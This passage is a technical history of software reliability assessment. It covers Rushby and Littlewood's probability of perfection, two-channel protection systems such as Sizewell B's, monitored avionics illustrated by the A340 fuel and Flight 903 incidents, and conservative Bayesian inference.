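Bertolino and Strigini dismiss the idea that 90% is believable for word processors and telephone exchanges. They find it plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit, provided people have checked it very carefully. It is also plausible when the claim covers one kind of failure, such as deadlock, and a formal proof rules it out.

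They would estimate the number from records of how many similar programs had turned out to be free of defects, or how often similar proofs had missed a defect, but nobody was collecting such records. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety*, wanted standards to require data collection, which could eventually show how often formal verification delivers a fault-free product. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002) made a start with a model that estimates how many faults remain at release from how many each development phase introduces and detects. They tried it at a company that gave them access to two safety-critical projects and data from many earlier ones.

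### From imperfection to failure

Littlewood presented the case for perfection as an apparent paradox. An assessor might believe that a system has a failure rate of zero but never that a system has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, although zero is the stronger claim. The two claims need different evidence. A claim of zero can rest on a simple design, a specification that plainly captures what the engineers need, and a proof that the program meets it. Anyone who claims 10⁻⁹ accepts that the program has faults and must show that they hardly ever cause failures, which would take an impossible amount of testing. Littlewood admitted that nobody can measure a probability of perfection directly, but observed that assessors rarely measure the pfd of a safety-critical system either and rely on expert judgement instead.

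Rushby set out how this probability leads to a probability of failure. On a randomly selected demand,

P(failure) = P(failure | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

Perfect software does not fail, so the first term is zero. If pnp stands for the probability of imperfection, then

P(failure) = pnp × P(failure | imperfect) ≤ pnp.

The inequality is based on the worst case, in which imperfect software fails on every demand. For a single demand the bound is crude, since a pnp of 0.1 guarantees only a pfd of 0.1 or less. The full product is more useful if the assessor can say something about both factors.

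Rushby's 2011 account describes the nuclear and aviation industries as each using only one of the factors. Nuclear assessors assume the software is imperfect, which sets pnp to 1, and test until they can claim a failure probability of 10⁻³. If they accepted that moderate assurance lowers pnp to 0.1, testing would need to show only 10⁻², which takes about 460 failure-free demands instead of 4,600. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software always fails, so their whole case depends on pnp.

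Rushby used this to explain a puzzle in DO-178B. The guidance sets 57 assurance objectives for software at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A, and the aviation rules associate the three levels with failure rates of about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nothing in the guidance explains why eight more objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable, or why one more should do so again. Level A mainly adds a stricter criterion for how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in the code, and such tests do not measure reliability. But meeting more objectives might well make perfection more probable. On this reading, an assurance level is evidence about pnp, from which the failure rate follows.

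This reading explains the levels but does not confirm their numbers. Rushby doubted that Level A delivers a pnp of around 10⁻⁹, even though no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error by 2011. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than 10⁹ hours. Rushby guessed that the actual failure rate was 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, and supposed that the massive testing of whole aircraft keeps the failure probability of imperfect software below 10⁻³. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a pnp of about 10⁻⁴. This is a rough calculation from two guesses, but the result is five orders of magnitude higher than the figure that Level A's safety record seemed to support.

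One could also ask experts about the objectives directly. In *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini suggest asking how many of the systems that meet all seven objectives in one section of DO-178C might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements.

### Two meanings of the probability

Some computer scientists object to applying probability to software because a program is either right or wrong. The reply for the probability of failure is that demands on the software arrive by chance. This argument does not apply to the probability of perfection, because a finished program either has a critical fault or does not, and future demands will not change that.

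Rushby gives the probability of perfection two meanings. The first is a frequency among all the programs that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same problem, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If 30 in every 1,000 of these programs have a critical fault, the probability that the developers happened to write a faulty one, pnp, is 0.03. The second is a degree of belief about the program at hand. An assessor who knows only the frequency will be 97% confident that the program is perfect. If the assessor then studies the code and finds it unusually clear, that confidence may rise, though the frequency has not changed.

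The objector is right that the program is either perfect or not, but the assessor still has to act without knowing which. Strigini and Povyakalo report the related view that software can be made correct and therefore ought to be. This is a reasonable demand of developers, but it gives a regulator no way to tell whether they have met it.

In practice an assessor uses both meanings. The frequency pnp is a parameter of the model, like the bias of a coin, and the assessor has beliefs about its value and about the chance that imperfect software fails. These beliefs may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the development team was good or poor. A good team means a pnp of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.001 for imperfect software, while a poor team means 0.5 and 0.1. The software's overall probability of failure is the average of the two products, 0.025. Multiplying the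 two averages instead gives 0.013, about half the correct figure. An assessor may therefore multiply the averages only when there is a good argument that the beliefs are independent. The cautious alternative is to set the failure probability of imperfect software to 1, which makes pnp an upper bound on the overall probability of failure.

### Where a proof can go wrong

To estimate pnp for formally verified software, an assessor has to consider how the software could fail despite its proof. Rushby lists three main hazards, the second of which covers both mistaken and incomplete formalization.

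The software may have the wrong requirements. Rushby considers this the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, and wrote in 2011 that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Yet the 2009 paper leaves this hazard out of the calculation because it assumes that the verified software will be a small monitor or backup whose requirements come directly from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe. An error in those requirements would discredit the entire certification. This is a fair reason not to blame the proof, but wrong requirements still make software imperfect by Rushby's own definition. An assessor who leaves them out of pnp must allow for them elsewhere, and for a full flight-control program they could easily be the largest item.

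The engineers may also formalize the right requirements wrongly. If the formal statements contradict one another, a prover can derive anything from them, but engineers can rule this out by exhibiting a model that satisfies them all. Statements that are consistent but don't mean what the engineers intended are harder to catch. Researchers ran mechanized checks on a number of specifications written by hand in the notation Z, some of them industrially significant, and found flaws in most. Rushby recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove things that should follow from it, looking for counterexamples to things that should not, and executing it where possible. Others have found flaws in Rushby's own specifications, though none that invalidated the theorems.

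A third possibility is that the proof leaves something out. Engineers often verify an algorithm or design that someone then translates by hand into the code that runs. The proof may treat a square root as exact, while the computer calculates it to finite precision. Analysis tools may also interpret the same specification differently. Rushby's remedy is to test the finished program thoroughly on its real hardware, using cases generated from the most detailed specification that the proof covers.

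Finally, the theorem prover may contain a bug and accept a false theorem. Rushby worries about this least, although it tends to be non-specialists' main concern. Some provers confine all the reasoning that matters to a small kernel. HOL Light's kernel, for example, has about 400 lines, and a stronger version of HOL Light has proved it sound. Other provers write a log of each proof for a separate, simpler program to check. All the major provers had had flaws, but as of 2009 Rushby knew of no false result that had come into wider use.

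From personal experience, Rushby ranks wrong formalization first among the remaining hazards, incompleteness second and prover bugs a distant third. For a verified channel that needs a pnp of about 10⁻⁴, Rushby would divide most of that budget between the first two hazards and leave 10⁻⁵ for the prover. An equal split would give the first two 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ each. Rushby says that an assessor could plausibly assign about 10⁻⁴ to each of them, which would bring the total to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the budget.

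These figures are judgements made without data, and they are too rough for a factor of two to mean much. Checking a frequency of one in 10,000 would take records of tens of thousands of comparable verifications. The ranking draws on some experience and is easier to believe than the figures. Later surveys of faults in verified software provided data to compare with both the ranking and the figures.

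The list of hazards resembles the philosopher James Fetzer's famous 1988 argument against program verification. As Bertolino and Strigini summarise it, even a correct proof concerns abstract objects, so it can show that code satisfies a formal statement but not that a physical computer running the code will do what its users need. Rushby reports that most people working on verification were unmoved, because they already knew about these hazards.

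A probability of perfection is a better answer than indifference. The assessor accepts that no proof guarantees that a machine will behave correctly, and estimates how likely the gap between the proof and the machine is to cause a failure. Engineers can then reduce each hazard to the level of risk that society has accepted for the system, without having to eliminate it. Fetzer's argument is compatible with the remaining doubt being small, but Rushby's budget does not show that it is as small as 10⁻⁴.

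Rushby thought a pnp of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ would be enough for a verified channel that works alongside another. Some systems with only one channel might need 10⁻⁶ or less, and Rushby left open whether anyone could credibly claim that.

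## Two channels, one of them possibly perfect, 2000–2012

For a system that works alone, a 99% probability of perfection guarantees only a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01 or less. The same probability is far more useful when the system is paired with a second channel that has passed realistic tests. Littlewood made this argument in a short note in 2000, after working on the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, and Littlewood and Rushby made it more rigorous in 2012.

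### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Sizewell B has generated electricity since February 1995 and is Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor (Office for Nuclear Regulation [ONR], 2025). Either of two separate systems can shut it down, so engineers call the pair a *one-out-of-two system*. The primary protection system's software is about 100,000 lines long, partly because it also tests the system's hardware and manages its redundant parts. The secondary system is hardwired, does much less and uses no software.

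Ministers described the plan to Parliament before the reactor started up. In Hansard (1989), Michael Spicer said that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults". Two years later another minister said, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

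Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system's 100,000 lines of code contained no faults. The experts had credited it with a pfd no better than 10⁻³, but the two systems together had to reach 10⁻⁷. Littlewood thought the assessors had reached this figure by crediting the secondary system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, which they considered very pessimistic for such simple equipment. They knew that the two systems might not fail independently, and relied on this pessimism to compensate. But nobody knew how strongly the failures depended on each other, so nobody could tell whether the pessimism was sufficient.

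Littlewood proposed claiming instead that the secondary system has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of being imperfect. Multiplying this by the primary system's 10⁻³ gives the required 10⁻⁷. This is valid only if the secondary system's imperfection and the primary system's failure are statistically independent. Littlewood found this more plausible than independence between the two systems' failures, but in 2000 it was still an assumption.

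### Deriving the bound

Littlewood and Rushby showed that part of the assumption was unnecessary. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand, and let pB be the probability that B is imperfect. Suppose for now that both numbers are known. On any demand A either fails or succeeds, and B is either perfect or not, which makes four cases:

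| Channel A on this demand | Channel B | Probability that the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Imperfect | At most 1 |
| Succeeds | Imperfect | 0 |
| Fails | Perfect | 0 |
| Succeeds | Perfect | 0 |

By the law of total probability, the system's pfd is the sum over the four cases of the probability of the case times the probability of system failure in that case. Three of the terms vanish, because the system is safe whenever A succeeds or B is perfect. This leaves

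pfd = P(system fails | A fails, B imperfect) × P(A fails, B imperfect).

The first factor is the chance that an imperfect B fails on a demand that has already defeated A. Littlewood and Rushby set it to 1, the worst possible value, so that B is of no use at all unless it is perfect. Then

pfd ≤ P(A fails, B imperfect) = P(A fails | B imperfect) × P(B imperfect).

The last factor is pB by definition. The other one asks how likely A is to fail on this demand, given that B has a fault somewhere. Since B's having a fault somewhere says nothing about which demand has just arrived, the answer is still pA. Hence

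pfd ≤ pA × pB.

That last step relies on two independent random draws. One picks channel B's program from all those its developers might have written, and determines whether B is perfect. The other picks a demand from the operational profile, and determines whether A fails. Whether B *fails on this demand*, however, depends on both draws, and a difficult demand could make both channels fail. When both channels contain faults, the probability that they fail together therefore includes a covariance term, which is hard to estimate.

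This bound may be far too high. If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. But if an imperfect B failed on only one in a hundred of the demands on which A fails, the true figure would be 10⁻⁷. An assessor can seldom justify the lower figure, because that requires knowing how the two channels' failures coincide.

The bound also holds only if B can handle every relevant demand. According to Spicer, Sizewell B's secondary system was not designed to respond to the rarest faults. B always fails on those demands, so the system's pfd equals A's. An assessor would have to treat them separately and argue that they are rare enough for a pfd of 10⁻³ to be acceptable.

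If pB were zero, the pair could never fail from a design fault, and A would no longer be a safety-critical system. A would still do most of the pair's work, because it can do more than B. Littlewood noticed that plants were starting to back up one elaborate software system with another, and suggested that a very simple backup might be better. British regulators still favour hardwired backups. In an assessment of the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, ONR describes a design that puts the hardwired protection system in safety class 1 and the main reactor protection system in class 2, and says this reinforces up-to-date good practice.

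### Why a valid proof is not enough

The same derivation fails at the third row of the table if "B is perfect" is replaced with "B has a valid proof of correctness". An auditor can check a proof, whereas nobody can check perfection directly, but a proof can be valid even when the specification is wrong. B may then stay silent in some real emergencies. If A also fails in one of them, the system fails, so the term in that row, which should be zero, can be positive.

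Littlewood and Rushby name three attributes a property needs to replace perfection. It must guarantee that the channel does not fail on the demand in question. It must be global, meaning that it belongs to the whole channel and does not vary from demand to demand. Its uncertainty must be aleatory, so that a fixed probability describes it as pA describes A. A valid proof is global, but it guarantees success only if the specification is right, which is a further uncertainty that the assessor could reduce by investigating. The assessor therefore uses the proof in the next step, as evidence about the value of pB.

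Littlewood and Rushby also limit what counts as a failure by taking the properties that B must satisfy directly from the safety case for the whole plant. The assessment has to cover each channel's whole design, including the parts that are not software. The derivation does not apply to a system with a lot of machinery for coordinating its channels, since that machinery could fail even when both channels work.

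### When doubts about one channel spread to the other

So far pA and pB have been known numbers. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and must average pA × pB over every pair of values that might be true. Let PA be the assessor's overall probability that A fails on a demand, and PB the overall probability that B is imperfect. As in the earlier example of good and poor development teams, the assessor can rely on PA × PB only if the beliefs about pA and pB are independent.

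The beliefs could easily be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less. An invented example shows how much this can matter. The assessor is 99% sure that both teams worked from the right safety requirements.

| | Assessor's probability | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements right | 0.99 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
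| Requirements wrong | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

Multiplying the first two averages gives 4 × 10⁻⁵, but the correct answer is 1.0 × 10⁻³, about 25 times as large. Nearly all of the risk comes from the unlikely case in the second row.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by removing the dangerous row from the product. The assessor estimates C, the probability that some fault common to both channels exists, such as a misread requirement or a defect in a shared part. If it does, they assume that A fails on every demand and that B is imperfect, so that the system always fails. If it does not, they treat the remaining beliefs as independent. The result is

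P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB now apply to the case without a common fault. For small C, the sum C + PA × PB is a slightly higher and simpler bound, in which the assessor can use the overall probabilities. With a C of 0.01, the example above comes out at about 0.01, ten times the correct answer.

The assumption that a common fault makes A fail on every demand gives an upper limit, since any less destructive common fault would do less harm than the formula allows. Taken literally, it is strange because such a fault would show up in A's first test unless the people judging the results shared the misunderstanding behind it.

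C may not capture every link between the beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a common fault is the only sound reason for a link, and they reject the alternative that difficult demands might connect the channels. B's perfection covers all demands at once, and a machine-checked proof is equally credible for all of them, so an assessor who notices that A fails more often on certain kinds of demand has no reason to change their opinion of B. Likewise, learning that part of B's safety case took more work should not change anyone's opinion of A, whose pfd comes from random testing.

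This argument is persuasive about difficult demands, but it doesn't account for the people who built the channels. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance that the company responsible for both does poor work. In that case pA is 10⁻² and pB is 0.1, and otherwise both are practically zero. The averages are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average product is 10⁻⁴, ten times PA × PB, although the two channels share no fault. A few thousand realistic tests would expose a pfd of 10⁻², so good test evidence on A limits the error from this kind of link between the channels. Where the tests are few or unrealistic, an assessor has to enlarge C to cover the link, and the formula doesn't show by how much. Later bounds don't assume that beliefs about the two channels are independent.

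### Numbers for the formula, and a floor beneath them

Littlewood and Rushby's worked example takes 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB:

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The figure for A is the easiest to defend, since statistical testing can support a pfd down to about 10⁻⁴. For B's probability of imperfection, Littlewood and Rushby draw on Rushby's earlier analysis of how proofs go wrong. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible and choose 10⁻², the most cautious. They admit that nobody had any experience of assessing such a probability. They also attach a severe condition, that if the final testing or verification of B reveals even one fault, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers must replace the whole channel.

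The figure for C comes from regulatory practice. British assessors commonly impose a *claim limit*, the lowest failure probability they will accept in a claim. Littlewood and Rushby put the usual limit for a whole system at around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and report that the British nuclear industry has a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. They interpret these limits as a judgement that some doubt about the top-level requirements always remains, however much work goes into removing it. They think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for genuine common-cause failure in a system whose channels share almost nothing, but they keep to 10⁻⁵ because C also has to account for any remaining dependence between the assessor's beliefs.

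An undated textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, applies the same formula with 10⁻³ for both channels and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. It gives the nuclear claim limit per operating hour, though the formula needs a probability per demand. Making B ten times better than in the original example reduces the result by less than half. The table shows the results as the channels improve further.

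| PA | PB | PA × PB | Bound with C = 10⁻⁵ | Bound with C = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The third row is the calculation Littlewood proposed for Sizewell B in 2000. With a C of 10⁻⁵, the result is a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁷, and no improvement to either channel can close the gap. With a C of 10⁻⁷, even the best pair in the table just misses the target. Assessors therefore cannot use the formula that grew out of Sizewell B to justify the figure required of the reactor's protection system, unless they accept a much smaller C than their own claim limits allow.

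Littlewood and Rushby suggest this may mean either that people should be sceptical of ultra-high reliability claims, especially those that depend on a very low probability of common-cause failure, or that the method is too crude because it lumps genuine common faults together with links between beliefs. Both could be true. A better treatment of beliefs could lower the second component of C, but a wrong requirement shared by both channels would still make both fail, and we can't determine how likely that is through calculations about the channels.

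### Shutting down when nothing is wrong

In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can shut down the reactor by itself. Adding a second channel therefore makes missed shutdowns rarer but unnecessary ones more common. Littlewood and Rushby include both kinds of failure in a single calculation of risk, which multiplies the rate of each failure by the loss it causes.

The two kinds need a common unit. A demand happens at a moment, whereas the absence of a demand lasts for hours or years, so they work with rates. If demands arrive at random at a rate d, missed shutdowns occur at a rate of at most d × (C + PA × PB). Let UA be the rate at which channel A causes unnecessary shutdowns. Channel B causes them only if it is imperfect in this respect too, which has a probability QB. Let UB be the rate at which it does so if it is imperfect. Then

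risk per unit time ≤ c₁ × d × (C + PA × PB) + cA × UA + cB × UB × QB,

where c₁ is the cost of a missed shutdown and cA and cB are the costs of unnecessary ones. The last two can differ, because one channel may drop the control rods while the other adds a substance that stops the reaction.

Suppose that a reactor meets one demand a year and that C + PA × PB is 2 × 10⁻⁵. It will miss a shutdown about once in 50,000 years. If B has a 1% chance of being imperfect in a way that causes an unnecessary shutdown every ten years, it will add an average of one unnecessary shutdown every 1,000 years. This is 50 times as frequent as a missed shutdown, but acceptable if the only harm is some lost electricity. The low demand rate reduces the first term, for missed shutdowns, but not the others, so where needless action is dangerous the designers have to make it very rare by other means.

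The last term is a product of two averages, which again assumes that the beliefs are independent. Littlewood and Rushby see no obvious reason for the beliefs to be linked here, but doubt about the quality of the development team could again link them.

### Monitored systems

A reactor can shut down to reach a safe state, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Designers can instead have one *operational channel* perform the whole function and add a simple *monitor* that raises an alarm if the channel behaves dangerously. After an alarm, other systems ignore the channel's output. This turns a malfunction into a loss of function, so something else must be able to take over. That is often possible on an aircraft because it already has duplicates of important equipment.

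In a 2006 position paper, certification authorities in the Americas and Europe expressed concern about relying on good development practice alone for a complex, full-time critical function. They suggested also using fault tolerance or simple designs. Littlewood and Rushby see this as another kind of claim limit, in which the authorities refuse to trust any complex single channel completely.

The earlier derivation carries over with few changes. The operational channel runs continuously, so it has a failure rate FA in place of a pfd. A dangerous failure goes unnoticed only if the channel fails and the monitor misses it, and a monitor that misses a failure is imperfect. The rate of missed failures is therefore at most FA × PB, where PB is now the monitor's probability of imperfection. To this they add M₁, the rate of missed failures caused by parts that the two share, such as sensors. False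 alarms come from the monitor alone or from shared parts, whose contribution is M₂. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a missed failure and a false alarm,

risk per unit time ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + FA × PB) + c₂ × (M₂ + UB × QB).

This formula has no C term. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor that checks a safety property is so different from the channel it watches that beliefs about the two can be independent. M₁ and M₂ play a part similar to C's in the arithmetic, but good design can make them small.

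Aircraft guidelines already let a Level C operational channel and a Level A monitor together count as a Level A system. The formula suggests why this might be reasonable. If Level C means a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the monitor has a pnp of 10⁻⁴, Rushby's rough estimate for Level A software, their product is the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. This match proves little, because Rushby's estimate came from two guesses and the calculation doesn't allow for shared sensors.

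Without evidence about how often an imperfect monitor gives false alarms, the designers need either a very strong claim, such as a QB of 10⁻⁶, or an alarm that does little harm. If testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would give false alarms at no more than 10⁻³ per hour, a QB of 10⁻³ brings the rate down to 10⁻⁶ per hour. At that rate, Rushby's example fleet would still have about ten false alarms over its 10⁷ flight-hours, which is acceptable if each one only lights a lamp but worrying if each one switches something off.

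Engineers can verify a monitor formally or generate it automatically from a formal statement of the properties it should check, but they still have to choose those properties. The software requirements of the operational channel are an obvious but poor source, because the faults tend to be there. Littlewood and Rushby again recommend taking properties from the safety case. Two incidents involving Airbus aircraft show how much depends on the choice.

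### The A340 that ran out of fuel in the wrong tanks

On 8 February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine over the Netherlands. A few minutes later a second engine began to fail. The tanks feeding them were empty, although the aircraft still had enough fuel on board to reach London. The pilots opened the valves connecting the engines to the other tanks, the second engine recovered, and they landed at Amsterdam on three engines.

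*Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007) gives the findings of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Two computers on the A340 control the transfer of fuel between tanks. Each rates its own health, and the one with the higher rating takes command. Nearly eight hours before the first engine lost power, the computer in command stopped operating the pumps and valves and sending warnings to the cockpit. It probably stayed in command because the other computer had a lower rating. A checking processor should have shut it down when a low-fuel warning failed to go out, but software errors prevented this.

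The A340 also had a backup, a separate unit that measured the fuel level and would send a signal when the first engine's tank fell to between 704 and 840 kilograms. But Airbus had programmed the flight warning computer to ignore that signal unless both control computers had failed, and one of them was still sending data. Littlewood and Rushby guess that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had more sensor data and could judge fuel levels better. By making the backup depend on the state of the system it was backing up, the designers created a common cause of failure.

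A low fuel level is also a late and indirect sign that the fuel system has gone wrong. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. A bad distribution appears hours before any tank runs dry, and monitoring it is unlikely to cause false alarms. They conclude that such a monitor would have suited the A340 even with only a modest probability of perfection, because the pilots would merely follow a troubleshooting procedure after a false alarm.

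The investigation's timeline supports them about the property. The A340 already had warnings for failed transfers, and the first was due seven minutes after the transfers stopped, while the ordinary low-level warning was not due until half an hour before the engine lost power. But both kinds of warning were supposed to come from the computer that had failed, so choosing the right property would have done no good unless a warning could reach the cockpit independently of that computer. Barnett recommended that the backup signal always trigger a warning, and Airbus developed new wiring and software to do this. At the time, European rules required independent low-fuel warnings on small aeroplanes and on helicopters but not on large airliners.

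### Flight 903 and the limits of a perfect monitor

Unlike the A340 incident, in which an alarm did not reach the pilots, the accident on American Airlines Flight 903 involved an automatic check that acted when it should not have. On 12 May 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida, rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet, seriously injuring one passenger. While the pilots tried to recover, their main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds.

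According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), the computers that drive the displays reset themselves if flight data changes implausibly fast, because such data probably comes from a fault. One limit was a roll rate of 40 degrees per second. Flight 903 really was rolling faster than that, so the reset removed accurate data when the pilots needed it most. Littlewood and Rushby describe a reset of an avionics data bus rather than the display computers, but this difference does not affect the argument.

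The check on Flight 903 met the standard of perfection because it reacted to roll rates above a limit, as its designers had specified. Their mistake was to treat a high roll rate as a sign of bad data. Littlewood and Rushby considered including the accuracy of the monitored property in the monitor's probability of perfection, but rejected the idea. A property such as "roll rate above 40 degrees per second" is a rough model of something outside the computer, and it works better in some situations than in others. It therefore has a reliability, which varies from one demand to the next.

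A small addition to their formula shows the consequence. Let φ be the probability that the monitored property looks normal when the operational channel has failed dangerously. The rate of missed failures is then at most

M₁ + FA × (φ + PB).

If φ is 0.1, lowering PB from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ reduces the second term by only 9%, from 0.11 × FA to 0.1 × FA, because proving the monitor correct lowers only PB, which is already smaller than φ. The same applies to false alarms, where the counterpart of φ is how often the property looks abnormal when nothing is wrong.

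Designers can move the threshold, but a limit set high enough to avoid false alarms in a stall will let more bad data through. They can also change what the alarm does. Littlewood and Rushby doubted that a better property was available for Flight 903 and thought a monitored design was probably wrong for that job. They suggested other changes, such as checksums that would let the receiving computer detect corrupted data directly.

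### Deadlines

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood applied the two-channel argument to programs that must finish each task by a deadline. Channel A runs all the tasks, and engineers measure how long they take. Channel B runs only the critical tasks on a simpler design, and engineers use static analysis to calculate an upper limit on their running time. The system has a timing failure only if both channels miss the same deadline, and its rate of timing failures is at most A's rate multiplied by the probability that B can ever miss a deadline.

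For timing faults, Burns and Littlewood argue that the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent, so no C is needed. Measurement and static analysis share no assumptions. Deciding whether a test succeeded is also easy, since it takes only a clock. They think it reasonable to put B's probability of imperfection below 10⁻³, and conclude that a real system could achieve fewer than 10⁻⁷ timing failures per hour. With a pnp of 10⁻³, channel A would need a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing.

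The independence comes partly from Burns and Littlewood's assumption that the deadlines are correct. They count a wrong deadline as a failure of the requirements process. If the specified deadline is too long for stable flight, both channels can meet it and the aircraft can still be lost. Someone assessing the whole aircraft has to include that possibility, which would take the place of C.

They also give an example of a proof that failed. In 1994 researchers published an analysis of message delays on the CAN bus, a communication link used in cars. They believed the analysis was correct, and manufacturers relied on it in at least 20 million vehicles. In 2007 other researchers found a flaw that could make the calculated delays too short. Burns and Littlewood report that the flaw would not have caused missed deadlines. A channel can therefore be perfect even if its proof is wrong, and a valid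 proof does not guarantee perfection. But the error went unnoticed for 13 years in a widely used analysis, so an assessor claiming a pnp of 10⁻⁴ has to explain why the same could not have happened to their own proof.

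## Conservative Bayesian inference and the worst-case prior, 2003–2013

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program is perfect, and the program then handles 1,000 realistic demands without failure. To combine these two pieces of evidence using Bayes' rule, the assessor also needs a distribution for the pfd in case the program is imperfect, and few assessors could defend one. Between 2003 and 2013, researchers at City removed the need to choose a distribution by calculating the worst result that any such distribution could produce.

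### Beliefs that an assessor can defend

A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of pfds between 0 and 1. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts in critical software can do this accurately. People judge probabilities well when they make frequent predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and horse-racing bookmakers do. A software expert works on comparatively few products and rarely learns the true pfd of a good one.

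A single statement, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵, is easier to defend. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall how people seemed to use such statements at Sizewell B. People there were reasonably confident that the primary protection system's pfd was better than 10⁻⁴. They would claim only 10⁻³, which seemed cautious enough to treat as the true figure in the rest of the plant's safety case.

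Whether it is cautious depends on what happens if the experts are wrong. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) describe an experiment in which 12 experts judged a safety function from a European nuclear research project. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 10⁻², but the mean of their distribution was also about 10⁻², because the remaining 10% of the probability included much worse values. The mean matters because it is the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand.

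*Conservative Bayesian inference*, or CBI, deals with this by taking the leftover doubt at its worst. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many different priors fit those statements, and each of them, updated on the test results, gives a different answer to the assessor's question. CBI reports the worst of these answers. If the question is whether a program that has handled n demands will survive m more, the answer is

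the minimum, over every prior that fits the statements, of E[(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ E[(1 − p)ⁿ],

where E stands for the average over all values of the pfd p, weighted by the prior. The denominator is the probability of passing the n tests, and the numerator is the probability of passing them and then surviving the next m demands. Whatever the assessor's full beliefs may be, they cannot lead to a lower figure than this minimum, so long as they agree with the statements.

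*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) credits Bishop and his colleagues with introducing CBI in 2011. But Strigini had already studied the case where the assessor states only the mean pfd, μ, in a 2003 technical report. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) proves that the worst prior in this case gives probability 1 to a pfd of μ, so the chance of surviving t demands is at least (1 − μ)ᵗ. This holds because (1 − p)ᵗ is a convex function of the pfd p, and the average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average.

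This bound never improves with testing. The worst prior is certainty that the pfd equals μ, and clean tests don't change that prior, so the bound is still (1 − μ)ᵗ after a million of them. For test results to improve the bound, the assessor has to state something other than the mean.

### Being 99% sure

Bishop and his colleagues consider an assessor who has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is no greater than y. Before any testing, the mean is highest if all the probability lies as far to the right as the statement permits. That puts 1 − x at y and the remaining x at a pfd of 1, so

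worst mean = (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵, this comes to 0.01001. The assessor is almost sure that the system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, but has not ruled out a 1% chance that it fails every time. The doubt x contributes a thousand times as much as the claim y. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that, for the Sizewell argument to work, the experts would have needed 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴ to treat 10⁻³ as true. To treat 10⁻⁵ as true, they would need more than 99.999% confidence in a bound lower than 10⁻⁵, and nobody would believe such a claim.

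A single successful demand rules out a pfd of 1, so the worst prior changes as soon as testing starts. Bishop and colleagues prove that it still has only two points. The probability 1 − x stays at y, but x moves to some lower value z. After n clean demands the mean is

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] ÷ [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx],

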